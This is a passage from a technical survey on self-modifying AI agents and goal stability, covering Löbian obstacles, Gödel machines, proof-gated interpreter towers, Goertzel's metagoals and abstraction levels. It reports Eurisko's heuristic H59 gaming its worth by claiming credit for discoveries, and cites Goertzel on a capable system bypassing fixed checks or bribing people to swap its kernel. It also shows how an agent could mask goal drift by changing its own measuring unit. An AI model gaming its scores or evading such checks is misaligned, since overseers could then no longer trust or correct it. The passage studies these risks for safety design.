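Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer several partial remedies. The simplest gives the parent stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₀ be a system, T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, which can approve one that reasons in T₁. The T₀ agent at the end of this sequence can't approve any successor that reasons as it does.

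Each rewrite moves the agent one system down the sequence, so each generation can prove less than its parent, although self-improvement is meant to increase what an agent can prove. Starting with a stronger system only delays the problem. An agent could start with a system that lets it trust every one of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. But its successor would have to use a particular system, perhaps T₁₀₀₀, and each later rewrite would again move one step down, until the agent reached T₀.

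One can avoid a last generation by constructing an endless series of systems, each of which proves that everything the next one proves is true. Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that the systems in such a series have only non-standard models. This means that a system's axioms are never all true of the ordinary whole numbers, only of larger collections that contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and the rest.

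The "procrastination paradox", which Fallenstein and Soares attribute to incorrect reasoning about self-trust, shows why that matters. An agent has to press a button, but any day will do. It may wait today if it can prove that a later version of itself will press the button. It knows that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that a still later version will. If the agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, and waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

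Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "parametric polymorphism" comes closer to letting an agent approve an exact copy of its own rule. One way to write it adds to arithmetic a symbol κ (kappa) for an unspecified whole number. Call the resulting system K, and let `□` now mean "K proves". For every statement φ about κ, K has the axiom

`if κ > 0 and □φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)`

K therefore trusts its own theorems about κ only when κ is replaced by κ − 1. Unlike the endless series, these axioms are true of the ordinary numbers for every value of κ, because they hold trivially when κ is 0, and if they are true for one value, they are true for the next.

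Let the goal G(κ) be "no accident in the next κ steps", and let each agent act only if K proves that its action leads to G(κ). The parent knows that its successor will have such a proof, so by the axiom the successor will avoid accidents for κ − 1 steps. If the parent's current step is also safe, there will be no accident for κ steps in total, and the parent can approve the successor. The successor uses the same rule, so the pattern can continue without end.

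Each generation loses one step of trust, but one step of time has also passed, which makes up for the loss. This works for goals with a built-in countdown, which are trivially met when κ is 0. If the goal is simply "no accident ever", the parent can't rule out that κ is 0, in which case the axiom gives it no reason to trust the successor. An outside observer who knows that K's axioms hold for every κ can conclude that these agents will never have an accident, but the agents themselves in general can't.

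Later work has moved from proof towards expected utility. *Tiling Without Omniscience* starts from a 2025 result on when an agent will see no advantage in modifying itself. That result assumes that the agent knows what its future self will find best. If the agent may be wrong about this by up to ε, no self-modification looks more than ε better than staying the same. To guarantee that the agent will tile, the error must also shrink to zero as the agent learns, and the bound must hold across all the situations that its self-modifications could bring about. An agent with a fixed error could still prefer a slightly different successor, and that successor could prefer another. In the agents that Tětek and colleagues studied, a small, persistent margin can do a lot of damage over time.

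### The same formula with another meaning

In the tiling model, a successor has the same goal if the formula G in its rules is the same as in the original agent's. Whether that formula expresses the same goal in both agents depends on what interprets it.

Suppose a Gödel machine considers a rewrite that keeps every axiom but makes `check()` treat ">" as "<". The successor would then adopt only rewrites it had proved harmful. Comparing the axioms would show no change, as with the thermostat's reversed interpreter. But the Gödel machine's proofs are about what the hardware will do when it runs the new code, so it would work out that the new `check()` leads to bad rewrites and low rewards, and reject the change.

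That protection stops at F. If someone replaces the processor with one that executes the "greater than" instruction wrongly, the hardware axioms become false. The machine may then prove false target theorems, even though no rewrite has taken place at the level of p and every formula is intact.

The procrastinating agents have a subtler version of the same problem. They all share the formula "there is a day on which the button is pressed". In a non-standard model, this formula can be true because of a "day" that comes after every day that actually arrives. The agents' designers meant a day that arrives, but the axioms cannot restrict the formula to such days.

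An agent that learns may also replace the vocabulary in which its goal is written. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls the result an ontological crisis, and MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* lists such crises among the unsolved problems of agents that are part of their world. Suppose a heating agent's first model of the world gives each room a single temperature, and its goal is to keep the study at 20 degrees. It then adopts a better model in which temperature varies within a room, and the study is at 18 degrees by the window and 22 by the door. The agent has met its goal if "the temperature of the study" now means the average of the two, but the study is too warm if the phrase means the temperature by the door, where the old sensor hangs.

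Both translations match the old model for rooms with the same temperature throughout, which are the only rooms it could describe. An agent can't use a proof from the old axioms to choose between them, because those axioms don't cover rooms with uneven temperatures. The successor therefore needs an extra definition to connect the two vocabularies, and requiring the same formula doesn't determine which definition to add.

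De Blanc proposed matching the states of the old model to those of the new one so that the two behave as similarly as possible, then carrying the utilities across the match. This gives a definite procedure where there was none, but more than one match may fit equally well. If the study and the bedroom look and behave alike in both models, for example, a match that swaps them fits as well as one that doesn't, and the agent may end up heating the wrong room.

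### Editing in place and building a copy

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents build successors, whereas the Gödel machine overwrites its own storage. Muehlhauser called these ex-vivo and in-vivo self-modification, and Steunebrink thought the same distinction applied separately to inspection. An agent might examine its live registers or a frozen copy of them, then change either itself or the copy. Steunebrink considered modifying a copy more general, and he suspected that live and frozen inspection could lead an agent to quite different conclusions about what to change.

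An agent that edits itself in place may permanently disable itself. An agent that instead builds a modified copy may be unable to switch off a flawed but powerful successor, or may find that doing so would be unethical.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, make one of the in-place risks precise. A running program can't put arbitrary content into the very cell that the processor is executing, because that content determines what happens next. It can replace the part of itself that does the modifying, which they call the kernel, in three steps:

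1. *Install.* The program stores the new kernel as inactive data.
2. *Delegate.* It changes the pointer that tells the processor where to start, so that the new kernel takes over.
3. *Rewrite.* The new kernel overwrites the old one, which is now inactive.

Whether this is editing or copying depends on the level of description. If the machine is everything in storage, it edited itself three times. If the machine is the program the processor is running, the old machine built a new one alongside itself, and the new one then erased the old. Löb's theorem applies equally to both descriptions, because in each a system that reasons in T has to establish, before the handover, that the system running afterward will act well.

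The difference matters more when the copy runs elsewhere, because the parent then survives. The two programs may compete for the same resources or read each other's code, as Ann's and Bob's programs do. A goal that mentions "this program" also becomes ambiguous, because it could refer to either one.

### Reading one's own text

The Gödel machine needs a description of its own software, and the proof of Löb's theorem needs a sentence that refers to itself. Kleene's second recursion theorem supplies this kind of self-reference for programs. For any program f that takes text as input, there is a program u that behaves as f does when given u's own text:

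`u = f ⌜u⌝`

Kavvos gives the construction, using two of the harmless operations on code, `app` to join pieces and `gnum` to encode them again:

```
W = λx. f (app x (gnum x))
u = W ⌜W⌝
  = f (app ⌜W⌝ ⌜⌜W⌝⌝)
  = f ⌜W ⌜W⌝⌝
  = f ⌜u⌝
```

The program contains a copy of one part, W, and instructions for assembling the rest. It can't contain a full copy of itself.

If u has type A, then its code has type `□A`, and f has type `□A → A`. The theorem therefore takes something of type `□A → A` and yields something of type A. If we read `□` as "T proves" instead of "code for", this is Löb's rule. Kavvos also states it as the Gödel-Löb axiom of provability logic, `□(□A → A) → □A`. For programs, the axiom describes a procedure that turns the code of f into the code of u.

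The two results share a form because both come from applying something to its own description. But the two readings of `□` differ on the point that matters for trust. Running code gives an operation of type `□A → A` for every A, whereas no consistent T can trust its own proofs in the corresponding sense, by proving `□P → P` for every P.

To see the effect of combining the two, take f to be the operation that runs code. The theorem then gives a program u that fetches its own text and runs it, so it never finishes. This program can have any type. If types were statements and programs were proofs, every statement would have a proof, which would make the system useless for proving things, though it could still serve as a programming language. Kavvos's consistency proof shows only that running a program in different orders never produces conflicting results, which is much weaker than showing that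 the system never proves a falsehood.

An agent can therefore have full access to its own source code and still be unable to prove that its conclusions are true. The Löbian obstacle also gives no reason to think that programs can't read and rewrite themselves.

### Matching the Gödel machine

Zhang and colleagues use the recursion theorem to construct "introspective self-improvement programs". Such a program simulates its own code for at most T steps (T is now a number), evaluates the record of the simulation, and modifies the code accordingly. Let g(x) be the new text that this process produces from a text x. The recursion theorem then gives a program ω with

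`φ_ω ≃ φ_g(ω)`

where `φ_e` is the function that program e computes and ≃ means that two functions are the same. Read literally, this equation defeats its purpose. It makes ω compute the same function as g(ω), its modified version, so the first rewrite changes no output at all. What they want is a program that *outputs* the text g(ω), which is how they define these programs in an appendix. One obtains it by applying the theorem to a function that turns x into a program that prints g(x). The two constructions differ only in whether g(ω) is something that ω does or something that ω writes down.

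They then fit the program with the Gödel machine's parts. The new evaluator accepts a change only if the simulation contains a valid proof of a target theorem, and the new modifier is a proof searcher. They prove that these programs and Gödel machines match up to "rewrite equivalence". Two systems are rewrite-equivalent if their rewrites can be paired in order so that

- they start with the same code, up to a fixed encoding
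- each pair of rewrites produces identical new code
- between rewrites, they give the same outputs for the same inputs.

The match is less surprising than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues put the Gödel machine's test for accepting a rewrite into their program, and describe the two tests as "definitionally equal". The result shows that a program built around the recursion theorem can contain a Gödel machine, but not that introspective programs in general have the Gödel machine's guarantee.

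Rewrite equivalence is also strict in some cases and lenient in others. Two systems can fail the test even though they have the same goals. For example, two Gödel machines with the same axioms and utility function fail if they try proofs in a different order and so adopt different successors, even if those successors differ only in the name of a variable.

However, the definition doesn't mention time. The Gödel machine runs its software directly on the hardware, while the introspective program runs a simulation of that hardware, and the proof of equivalence is in terms of simulated cycles. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a machine that tries to settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and earns a reward of 1/t if it takes t units of time. If the simulation takes ten real cycles for every simulated one, the introspective program makes the same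 rewrites and produces the same proof, but earns a tenth of the reward. Its hardware axioms are true only of the simulated computer. The optimality guarantee that Zhang and colleagues carry over from the Gödel machine therefore holds inside the simulation, but extending it to the real computer requires a further argument about speed.

The Löbian obstacle also carries over. Zhang and colleagues say they avoid it by requiring only approximate trust in a successor, over T simulated steps. That applies to their original evaluator, which judges a program by its behavior in a short simulation. The evaluator that matches the Gödel machine requires a proof about the machine's entire remaining lifetime. Using this evaluator restores both the optimality guarantee and the obstacle.

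## What if the rule for approving changes can itself be changed?

A Gödel machine may rewrite even its own test for accepting rewrites, but the proofs this requires are hard to find. Amin settles for a weaker property that is much easier to prove. Under what Amin calls "reasonable reflection", a program may change the rules that run it, including the rules for approving changes, but each change must come with a proof that it preserves certain earlier results.

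### A gate between levels

Amin divides such a system into three parts. The substrate is the thing that changes, such as an interpreter. The proposer, which may be a person, a search procedure or a language model, suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. The gate checks the evidence and admits or refuses the change. This follows the design of LCF, a proof assistant from the 1970s, in which a large, fallible program searches for proofs and a small checker validates them, so only the checker has to be correct.

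In the main example, the substrate is a tower of interpreters modelled on Black, with a gate at each boundary between levels. The gate between levels 0 and 1 consults a policy stored at level 1, which admits only conservative extensions. A new application rule R₁ conservatively extends an old rule R₀ if, for every call c and value v,

`R₀(c) = v  implies  R₁(c) = v`

Calls that fail under R₀ are exempt, so R₁ may treat them in any way at all.

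### One change admitted, one refused

Under the multiplication rule from Black, `(2 3 4)` gives 24 instead of an error. A program at level 0 proposes to store this rule as `base-apply`, with a proof in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. The proof goes by cases. If the item in function position is a number, the old rule fails, so there is nothing to preserve. If it is a function of any kind, the new rule passes the call to the old one, so the results agree. Lean's kernel, the small component that checks every proof, accepts the proof, and the gate admits the change.

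Amin publishes several versions of the code under the username namin. In one, *lean-emerald*, Lean checks the proof in advance and stores it with the rule as an approval. When a running program tries to install a rule, the gate checks for a matching approval. It compares the rules' structure, so even a harmless rewording of the multiplication rule would need its own approval.

The refused change is a wrapper that doubles every numeric result. Under it, `(+ 1 2)` would give 6, which makes the required statement false, so no valid proof exists. *lean-emerald* also includes a gate that admits every change. With that gate, a program can install the multiplication rule and then the doubling wrapper, after which `(2 3 4)` gives 48.

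### Which results count as old

Conservative extensions compose. If R₁ keeps every result of R₀, and R₂ keeps every result of R₁, then R₂ keeps every result of R₀, so approving the thousandth change doesn't require re-examining the first 999.

This depends on comparing each rule with its predecessor. *lean-emerald* compares each rule with the original instead. That standard also allows a rule that *adds* when a number is in function position, since it agrees with the original wherever the original succeeded. Installing it after the multiplication rule would change the result of `(2 3 4)` from 24 to 9. *lean-grey*, by namin, requires policies that are sound whatever the current rule is, and a sound policy would refuse the addition rule at that point. Programs older than both changes are safe under either standard, but an agent that has learned to use the multiplication rule and built its plans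 on it is safe only under *lean-grey*'s.

### Changing the policy

A program can also replace policies, since they are stored in the tower, but in Amin's design it can do so only through the gate one level up. To change the policy at level 1, it has to pass the gate between levels 1 and 2, which uses the policy at level 2. That policy can change only through the gate above it, and so on.

The main theorem of *lean-grey* concerns a tower in which programs can replace policies with others from a fixed table. If every policy in the tower and in the table is sound, no program can break old results at any level, however far up it reaches, and all the policies remain sound.

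The condition on the table is essential. In one of the code's demonstrations, the tower starts with a policy that rejects every change. A program replaces it with one that accepts every change, then installs the multiplication rule, which is harmless. But the new policy isn't sound, so the theorem doesn't cover this tower. namin proves that under the same policy a program can install a rule that overwrites the built-in operations with 0. The tower can safely change its own policies only because somebody outside it has vetted the whole table. The code leaves open whether a program inside the tower could do the vetting. namin expects a limit like Gödel's but has not formalised one.

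The timing of the check also matters. Evaluating a proposal means running code, and that code could switch to a laxer policy before the gate checks the result. The interpreter in *lean-green*, by namin, prevents this by fixing the policy for approving changes before it evaluates the proposal.

### What Lean has checked

Lean has checked two main results in *lean-emerald*. First, every state that programs can reach from a standard tower contains only application rules that extend the original. Second, any program that gives a value in the original tower gives the same value in the changed one, provided the program doesn't itself alter the tower. The gate in these theorems is an input that stays the same throughout a run. *lean-grey* has replaceable policies, but each of its rule changes must consist only of a test and what to do when it succeeds.

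Anyone who relies on these results still has to trust Lean's kernel, the compiler and the hardware. *lean-green* also notes that its main theorem covers only the first change to the application rule, and that no theorem covers the program that runs the whole procedure. That program prompts Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write changes as Lean text. Lean executes some commands while it is still processing the text, before any gate runs, so a malicious proposal could damage the computer that hosts the tower without being admitted or altering any of the tower's rules. namin describes this part as demonstration scaffolding and warns against treating it as a security boundary.

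### An approved change that heats an empty house

Even a flawless proof of conservative extension protects a goal only if the goal is expressed in the results that the proof preserves.

A thermostat might compute its target temperature by evaluating an expression in such a tower, and leave the heater off whenever the evaluation fails. Suppose its owner meant the holiday setting to be `(+ 2 15)`, two degrees above a base of 15, but typed `(2 15)`. The evaluation fails every holiday, and the empty house stays cold. Then the thermostat proposes the multiplication rule with a valid proof, and the gate admits it. On the next holiday, the thermostat evaluates `(2 15)` by multiplying and heats the empty house to 30 degrees.

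Every expression that used to give a target still gives the same one. An observer who identifies the goal with those targets can cite a machine-checked proof that the thermostat kept its goal, but someone who judges the goal by the heating will say it changed and can cite the gas bill as evidence.

One could require changes to preserve failures too. But then a call that fails now could never be given a meaning, so the gate would reject the multiplication rule and every other new instruction. It would approve little except rewrites that give the same answers faster.

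A language with an error handler would make the problem visible inside the tower. For example, the program "evaluate `(2 15)`, and if that fails, return 0" would return 0 under the old application rule and 30 under the new one. The new rule would still extend the old one call by call, but it would change the results of some whole programs. The theorem about whole programs therefore depends on what programs in the language can observe.

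The main policy in *lean-green* admits any rule that passes non-numeric calls to the old rule. It does not restrict how the new rule handles calls with a number in function position, which failed under the old rule. The new rule could multiply, for example, or start further changes to the tower. The theorem guarantees only that some number of steps will be enough to produce the old result, so an admitted change may make an agent slower. The standard also preserves the old rule's mistakes, so if the old rule computed a wrong target, an extension has to keep computing it.

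### Eurisko: judging changes by their results

Around 1980, Douglas Lenat built a program that changed its own rules without requiring proofs. *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to look for new ideas in fields from number theory to chip design. Each heuristic was a data structure that other heuristics could inspect and rewrite. Lenat saw no need to separate rules about rules from other rules.

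Eurisko tried changes and kept records of how they turned out. It once generalised a successful heuristic, H12, by replacing an AND in its condition with an OR. The new version was flagged as potentially relevant far more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in conditions.

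This method can work only while the records are accurate. One heuristic that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat found that whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This kind of cheating was hard to stop because the heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

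Lenat also vetted Eurisko's changes himself. When Eurisko designed fleets for a space-war game, he reviewed its work after every twelve hours or so of running, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. The fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982, and Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40 per cent. Eurisko could also rewrite its main control loop, but according to Lenat this "has always resulted in bugs".

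A gate for conservative extensions would have helped in some of these cases. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, that checks whether two references point to the same object, and a slower one, EQUAL, that checks whether two structures have the same contents. Eurisko sometimes replaced EQUAL with EQ in its own code. Most of these edits were bugs because some comparisons that had returned true now returned false, and the gate would have blocked those edits. It would have allowed another of Eurisko's ideas, trying EQ first inside EQUAL, which left every answer unchanged and saved time because of a flaw in that version of Lisp.

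But the same gate would have stopped Eurisko from learning to design fleets. A heuristic that comes to prefer many small ships to a few large ones gives a new answer to an old question, which a conservative extension may not do. Whether the gate would block H59 depends on what counts as a result. It would if the lists of discoverers count, but not if only the conjectures do.

### Goals that settle down

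A designer who wants an agent's goals to develop, but not too fast, needs a standard that allows some change. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving the agent a goal about its own goals. Let G(t) be its goals at time t, N a fixed interval, d a distance between goals and c a number below 1. The metagoal is to modify itself so that

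`d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N))`

Each change of goals must be smaller than the one before by at least the factor c. (As written, an agent that never changes its goals violates the metagoal, since no distance is less than 0. Writing ≤ repairs this.)

Suppose a heating agent moves its target from 20 degrees to 28, 32, 34, 35 and so on, halving the step each time. With c at 0.6, every change satisfies the metagoal, and the target approaches 36, 16 degrees above where it began. In general, the metagoal keeps the total drift below the first step divided by 1 − c, which is 20 degrees here. This limit is proportional to the first step, so a large first step still allows a large drift.

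The verdict also depends on how we measure distance. The agent's steps are 8, 4, 2 and 1 in degrees, but 1, 2, 1 and 1 if we count the characters that change in the stored number. By the character count, the agent violates the metagoal at its second step. The choice of goal space matters too. Fitting the reversed interpreter changes nothing if a goal is just a target temperature, but almost everything if a goal is a pattern of heating.

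To show that such a system reaches a stable condition, Goertzel turns to fixed-point theorems. Let R(t) be the probability distribution over the system's possible states, goals included, and let F be the operator that takes this distribution to the one a longer interval later. By the contraction mapping theorem, if the space is complete (it contains the limits of its converging sequences) and there is some c < 1 with

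`d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)`

for *all* x and y, then F has exactly one fixed point, and applying F repeatedly leads there from any start. Goertzel describes the treatment as semi-formal, with proofs sketched, and suggests that F may contract on average.

The metagoal doesn't guarantee this condition, because it compares successive steps of one system, while the theorem compares different systems. For example, if two heating agents start at 20 and 40 degrees and make the same steps, each half the size of the last, both satisfy the metagoal. But they always stay 20 degrees apart, so F does not contract.

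If F does contract on the whole space, the system ends up with the same distribution of goals whatever goals its designers chose, which is hardly goal preservation. To show that the system keeps its initial goals, one has to apply the theorem to a small region around them and prove that the system never leaves it.

Goertzel also considers moderated goal evolution, in which goals keep changing at a measured pace. One route uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point for any continuous map from a nonempty, compact, convex set to itself. There may be several fixed points, and the theorem gives no method for reaching one. Individual systems can also change a great deal while their distribution stays fixed. For example, if half the agents in a large group have the goal of heating and the other half cooling, and every agent switches goals at each step, the distribution never changes.

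In the most flexible versions, the metagoal and the distance may change too. An agent could then raise its target by one degree at every interval forever, while doubling its unit of distance each time. If it compares each new measurement with the one it recorded before, it will find changes of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and conclude that its goals are settling down. Measuring successive changes in the same unit would reveal the drift, but this safeguard works only if the agent cannot remove it.

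### Where approval stops

Lenat's protected code, the vetted table in *lean-grey* and the fixed ruler all suggest an objection to Amin's tower. Each gate's policy may be subject to the gate above it, but the series ends in something that no gate approved, which in practice is Lean's kernel and whatever runs it.

Adding another check still leaves something unchecked. *Milawa* is a theorem prover that can check and install extensions of itself. To run it, its developers wrote a Lisp system with 8,200 lines of machine code, which they verified in another prover, HOL4. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015) reports that 200 lines of C, which allocate memory and hand over control to the verified code, remained unverified. A prover also needs an extra assumption to prove its own logic sound. In their work on such a proof for HOL, the logic behind HOL4, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015)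 reduced this assumption to a standard axiom about the existence of very large infinite sets.

Another program in Amin's collection, *climber*, lets a proposer add an axiom scheme to a proof system only if Lean accepts a proof that the scheme is sound. A small base system gains an axiom from which the extended system can derive the base system's consistency. The base system provably could not derive this itself, because it has no rules for its provability symbol, which is a simpler reason than Gödel's theorem. The system gets stronger, but the assurance that each new scheme is sound always comes from Lean, which doesn't change.

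A defender of the tower can accept all this. The last checker has to be correct for a guarantee to hold, but nothing has to have approved it. A checker for one stated property can be small enough to inspect, and it needn't grow as the agent gets smarter, since a smarter agent only sends it longer proofs. A fixed checker also avoids the Löbian obstacle. The agent never has to trust its successor's reasoning, because the same checker will review the successor's proposals.

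Small checkers do contain errors. Lean's release notes report fixes for several bugs that affected the soundness of its kernel, some of which could also affect proofs exported for checking elsewhere. A second checker reduces this risk, because both checkers would then have to accept a false proof. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* shows that a kernel one programmer wrote from scratch in another language accepted Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, in about 37 minutes.

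So the defence works for a stated property such as conservative extension. But a correct kernel would still have approved the rule that heated the empty house, because a kernel can't check whether that property captures the owner's goal.

Goertzel instead questions whether any part of a capable system will stay fixed. Such a system might route its behaviour around the fixed part, or ask, bribe or negotiate with people to change it. The first could happen in the tower, because an admitted rule can do anything with calls that used to fail. The second could happen without any change that a gate would detect. If an engineer agrees to install a different kernel, the tower's theorems remain true of the old one, and every level may look the same from inside.

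## When does a verdict at one level hold at another?

People who inspect one level of a machine usually want to know about another. For example, a reviewer reads source code to learn what a program will do when it runs, and a tenant reads a thermometer to check whether the thermostat is still set correctly. We can state exactly when such inferences are sound.

### Two conditions on a map

Let S be the set of a machine's detailed states, and let the update rule F map each state to the next. Let H be a set of coarser states, and let the function a map each detailed state to a state in H. For example, a state in S might specify every bit in a computer's memory, and a state in H only the contents of one file.

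H is closed if detailed states with the same image always move to states with the same image:

`if a(s) = a(s′), then a(F(s)) = a(F(s′))`

At a closed level, the current coarse state determines the next one, so the level has its own update rule. If the machine takes inputs, the current coarse state must determine the next one for each input.

Suppose an observer attributes a goal `g(s)` to each detailed state s. If the goal depends only on the state's image in H, we can write `g(s) = k(a(s))` for some function k. A rewrite then changes `g(s)` exactly when it changes `k(a(s))`. An observer of S who uses g and an observer of H who uses k will therefore always agree on whether the goal changed, even if they describe it differently, as when one gives a target temperature in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit.

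If the goal depends on more than the image, there are two detailed states, s and s′, with the same image but different goals. When a rewrite takes the machine from s to s′, the observer of S reports a new goal. An observer who sees only H has the same evidence before and after, so they will report that the goal stayed the same.

The two observers will agree on whether an agent *has kept* its goal as long as the goal depends only on H, but predicting from H whether the agent *will keep* it also requires closure. Suppose H contains only a thermostat's current target. The observers then agree about every past change, since H is simply the list of goals. But suppose the thermostat is the one that edits its rule each night, and count its clock as part of S. Its target is 20 degrees both at noon and just before nightfall. A minute after noon the target is still 20, but a minute after the second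 reading it is 25. H is therefore not closed, and nobody can tell from the target alone whether the thermostat is about to change it.

### The thermostat again

The condition on g accounts for all four thermostat cases. Let a detailed state record the program text, the interpreter and the clock, and let g be what the heating rule does when that interpreter runs it.

The reversed interpreter changes g but not the text, and the nightly edit changes g but not the function from clock and temperature readings to heater settings. In each case, an observer who looks only at the unchanged level misses the change. The rewording and the fixed two-part rule change nothing that any observer counts as the goal, so all the observers agree.

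A level H that records only the program text and the room temperature is not closed, because the text alone doesn't determine behaviour when the interpreter can change. If two machines start with the same program text at 18 degrees, the room warms to 19 with the normal interpreter and cools to 17 with the reversed one.

If S includes only machines with the normal interpreter, the same H is closed. Closure therefore depends on which detailed states S includes, and we can make almost any level look closed by leaving enough states out. Everitt and colleagues did something like this when they held fixed the map from names to policies.

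### Source code and the program that runs

The gap between text and behaviour matters in computer security. A compiler translates human-readable source code into an executable, the file that a machine runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a compiler's source can look unchanged while the compiled program behaves differently, so a reviewer who checks every line of the source will find nothing wrong. Thompson added that such faults get harder to detect at lower levels, and that one in a processor's microcode would be almost impossible to find.

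Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, defined an executable as corresponding to its source if it behaves as the source specifies whenever the environment that runs it behaves correctly. If the two levels correspond, a reviewer can apply a verdict about the source to the executable.

Wheeler's check uses a separate compiler that there is good reason to trust for this job. The trusted compiler first compiles the source of the suspect's "parent", the compiler that supposedly produced the suspect. The resulting program then compiles the suspect's own source, and the tester compares the output with the suspect's executable bit by bit. Two compilations are necessary because different compilers normally turn the same source into different files, so the new parent's executable will normally differ from the original parent's. But if both parents are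 correct, they do the same thing and should produce identical files from the suspect's source.

Wheeler proved formally that, under stated assumptions, a match shows that a compiler's source code and executable correspond. He demonstrated the check on four compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it detected the one that had been deliberately corrupted. Rebuilding the suspect compiler by the process that supposedly created it is a simpler test, but a corrupted compiler can pass it.

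A match does not show that the source is good, because if the source specifies a bad goal, a faithful executable will pursue it. The check also relies on the processor, as Wheeler's definition states. An agent that patches its own executable directly will fail the comparison even if the patch is harmless, because the source no longer describes the file that runs.

### A rock that changes its goal every minute

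So far the maps have been natural ones, such as "read the file" or "watch the heater". If any map is allowed, verdicts about goals become worthless. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system carries out every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) sets out and replies to this argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

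Putnam assumed that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity keep disturbing it. From 12:00 to 12:07, the rock passes through seven sets of states, s₁ to s₇, one in each minute. An automaton alternates between two states, A and B. If we map s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ to A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ to B, the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton: A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

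If A stands for "aims at 20 degrees" and B for "aims at 25", the rock has changed its goal six times in seven minutes. If we instead map all seven sets to A, it has kept its goal throughout. Both maps pass the closure test if we check only the minutes that actually occurred.

Chalmers replied that the map must also hold for states that did not occur. An automaton's rule specifies what *would* follow if the machine were in a given state, however it got there. The rock fails this test. On a slightly warmer day, it might have gone from a state labelled A into one with no label. Also, nothing in the rock corresponds to any states of the automaton that don't come up in those seven minutes.

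Bishop rejects this appeal to counterfactuals in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. Whether or not his objection succeeds in the debate about minds, it has little force here, because claims of goal stability are often counterfactual themselves. To call an agent reflectively stable is to say what it would do with opportunities for change that it may never get.

### Memory, inputs and separate parts

Chalmers found that counterfactuals alone are too weak a requirement for implementing an automaton. Suppose a system contains a clock, which runs through its states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we map successive clock states to the automaton's run from its starting state. We use other dial settings for runs from any automaton states not yet covered. Every claim about what the system would do if it were in a given state is then true, so by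 this requirement a system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs.

Chalmers proved a similar result for automata with inputs, which are harder to match because their next state also depends on the input. A system with a dial and a record of all its inputs implements *every* automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, such a system that outputs 0 for every number it receives would implement a program that tests each number for primality and then outputs 0 regardless of the result.

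The same trick works on the thermostats. If the two-part thermostat keeps a log of its readings, we can map every log ending with a night reading to "25 is stored" and every log ending with a day reading to "20 is stored". For any sequence of readings, the mapped states follow one another as the nightly edits do, and the heater responds correctly. Under this map, the two-part thermostat changes its stored target every evening, even though it never edits itself.

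To block such maps, Chalmers proposed describing machines by states with several parts, each of which must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The parts must also affect one another as the automaton requires, whatever combination of states they are in. In the nightly-edit thermostat, a memory cell holds the target. If someone overwrites that cell just before the heating rule reads it, the heater responds to the new number. Changing the last entry in the other thermostat's log doesn't affect the heater, so the log doesn't function as a stored target.

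The test still admits some false matches, but they require enormous systems. In Chalmers's example with three parts, the system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. The test may also be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves data around as space becomes free, so a stored goal may have no fixed region. Chalmers suggested first matching the hardware to a more complex automaton that includes the memory addresses, then relating that automaton to the simpler one.

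### Testing a level by intervention

Overwriting the memory cell is an intervention. Computer scientists have a general theory, called causal abstraction, of how interventions at one level should match those at another. A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each. An intervention sets some variables by hand and leaves the other equations unchanged.

The basic requirement in *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) is that two procedures give the same result. One can intervene on the detailed model and translate the outcome into the coarse model's terms, or translate the intervention first and apply it to the coarse model. In one of the paper's examples, the detailed model has 99 voters, and the coarse one has only the totals for three groups and the winner. Choosing which of two advertisements to run works equally well in both. But it is unclear what change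 to a group's total should correspond to making voter number 3 vote yes.

"Abstracting Causal Models" shows that a looser earlier definition, called exact transformation, lets completely unrelated models match. If the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and the background conditions never vary, then each model needs to reproduce just one outcome. This resembles Putnam's rock, where the mapping has to fit only what actually happened.

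Another of their examples applies to goals. It compares two models of the variables X₁ and X₂. In one model X₂ copies X₁, and in the other the two are independent. If testers of the independent model always set both variables to the same value, and translate this as setting X₁ alone in the copying model, the models match perfectly. Now suppose X₁ is the goal written in an agent's memory and X₂ is the goal it pursues. Testers who always change the two together will never learn whether the written goal influences the agent.

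Beckers and Halpern close this loophole by letting the map between states determine the map between interventions. They also require every coarse state to correspond to some detailed state. They expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version. It sorts the detailed variables into separate clusters, one for each coarse variable, much like Chalmers's regions. They conjectured that, given a few minor conditions, any abstraction that supports all interventions on the coarse variables is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives counterexamples, so supporting all those interventions doesn't seem to guarantee separate clusters.

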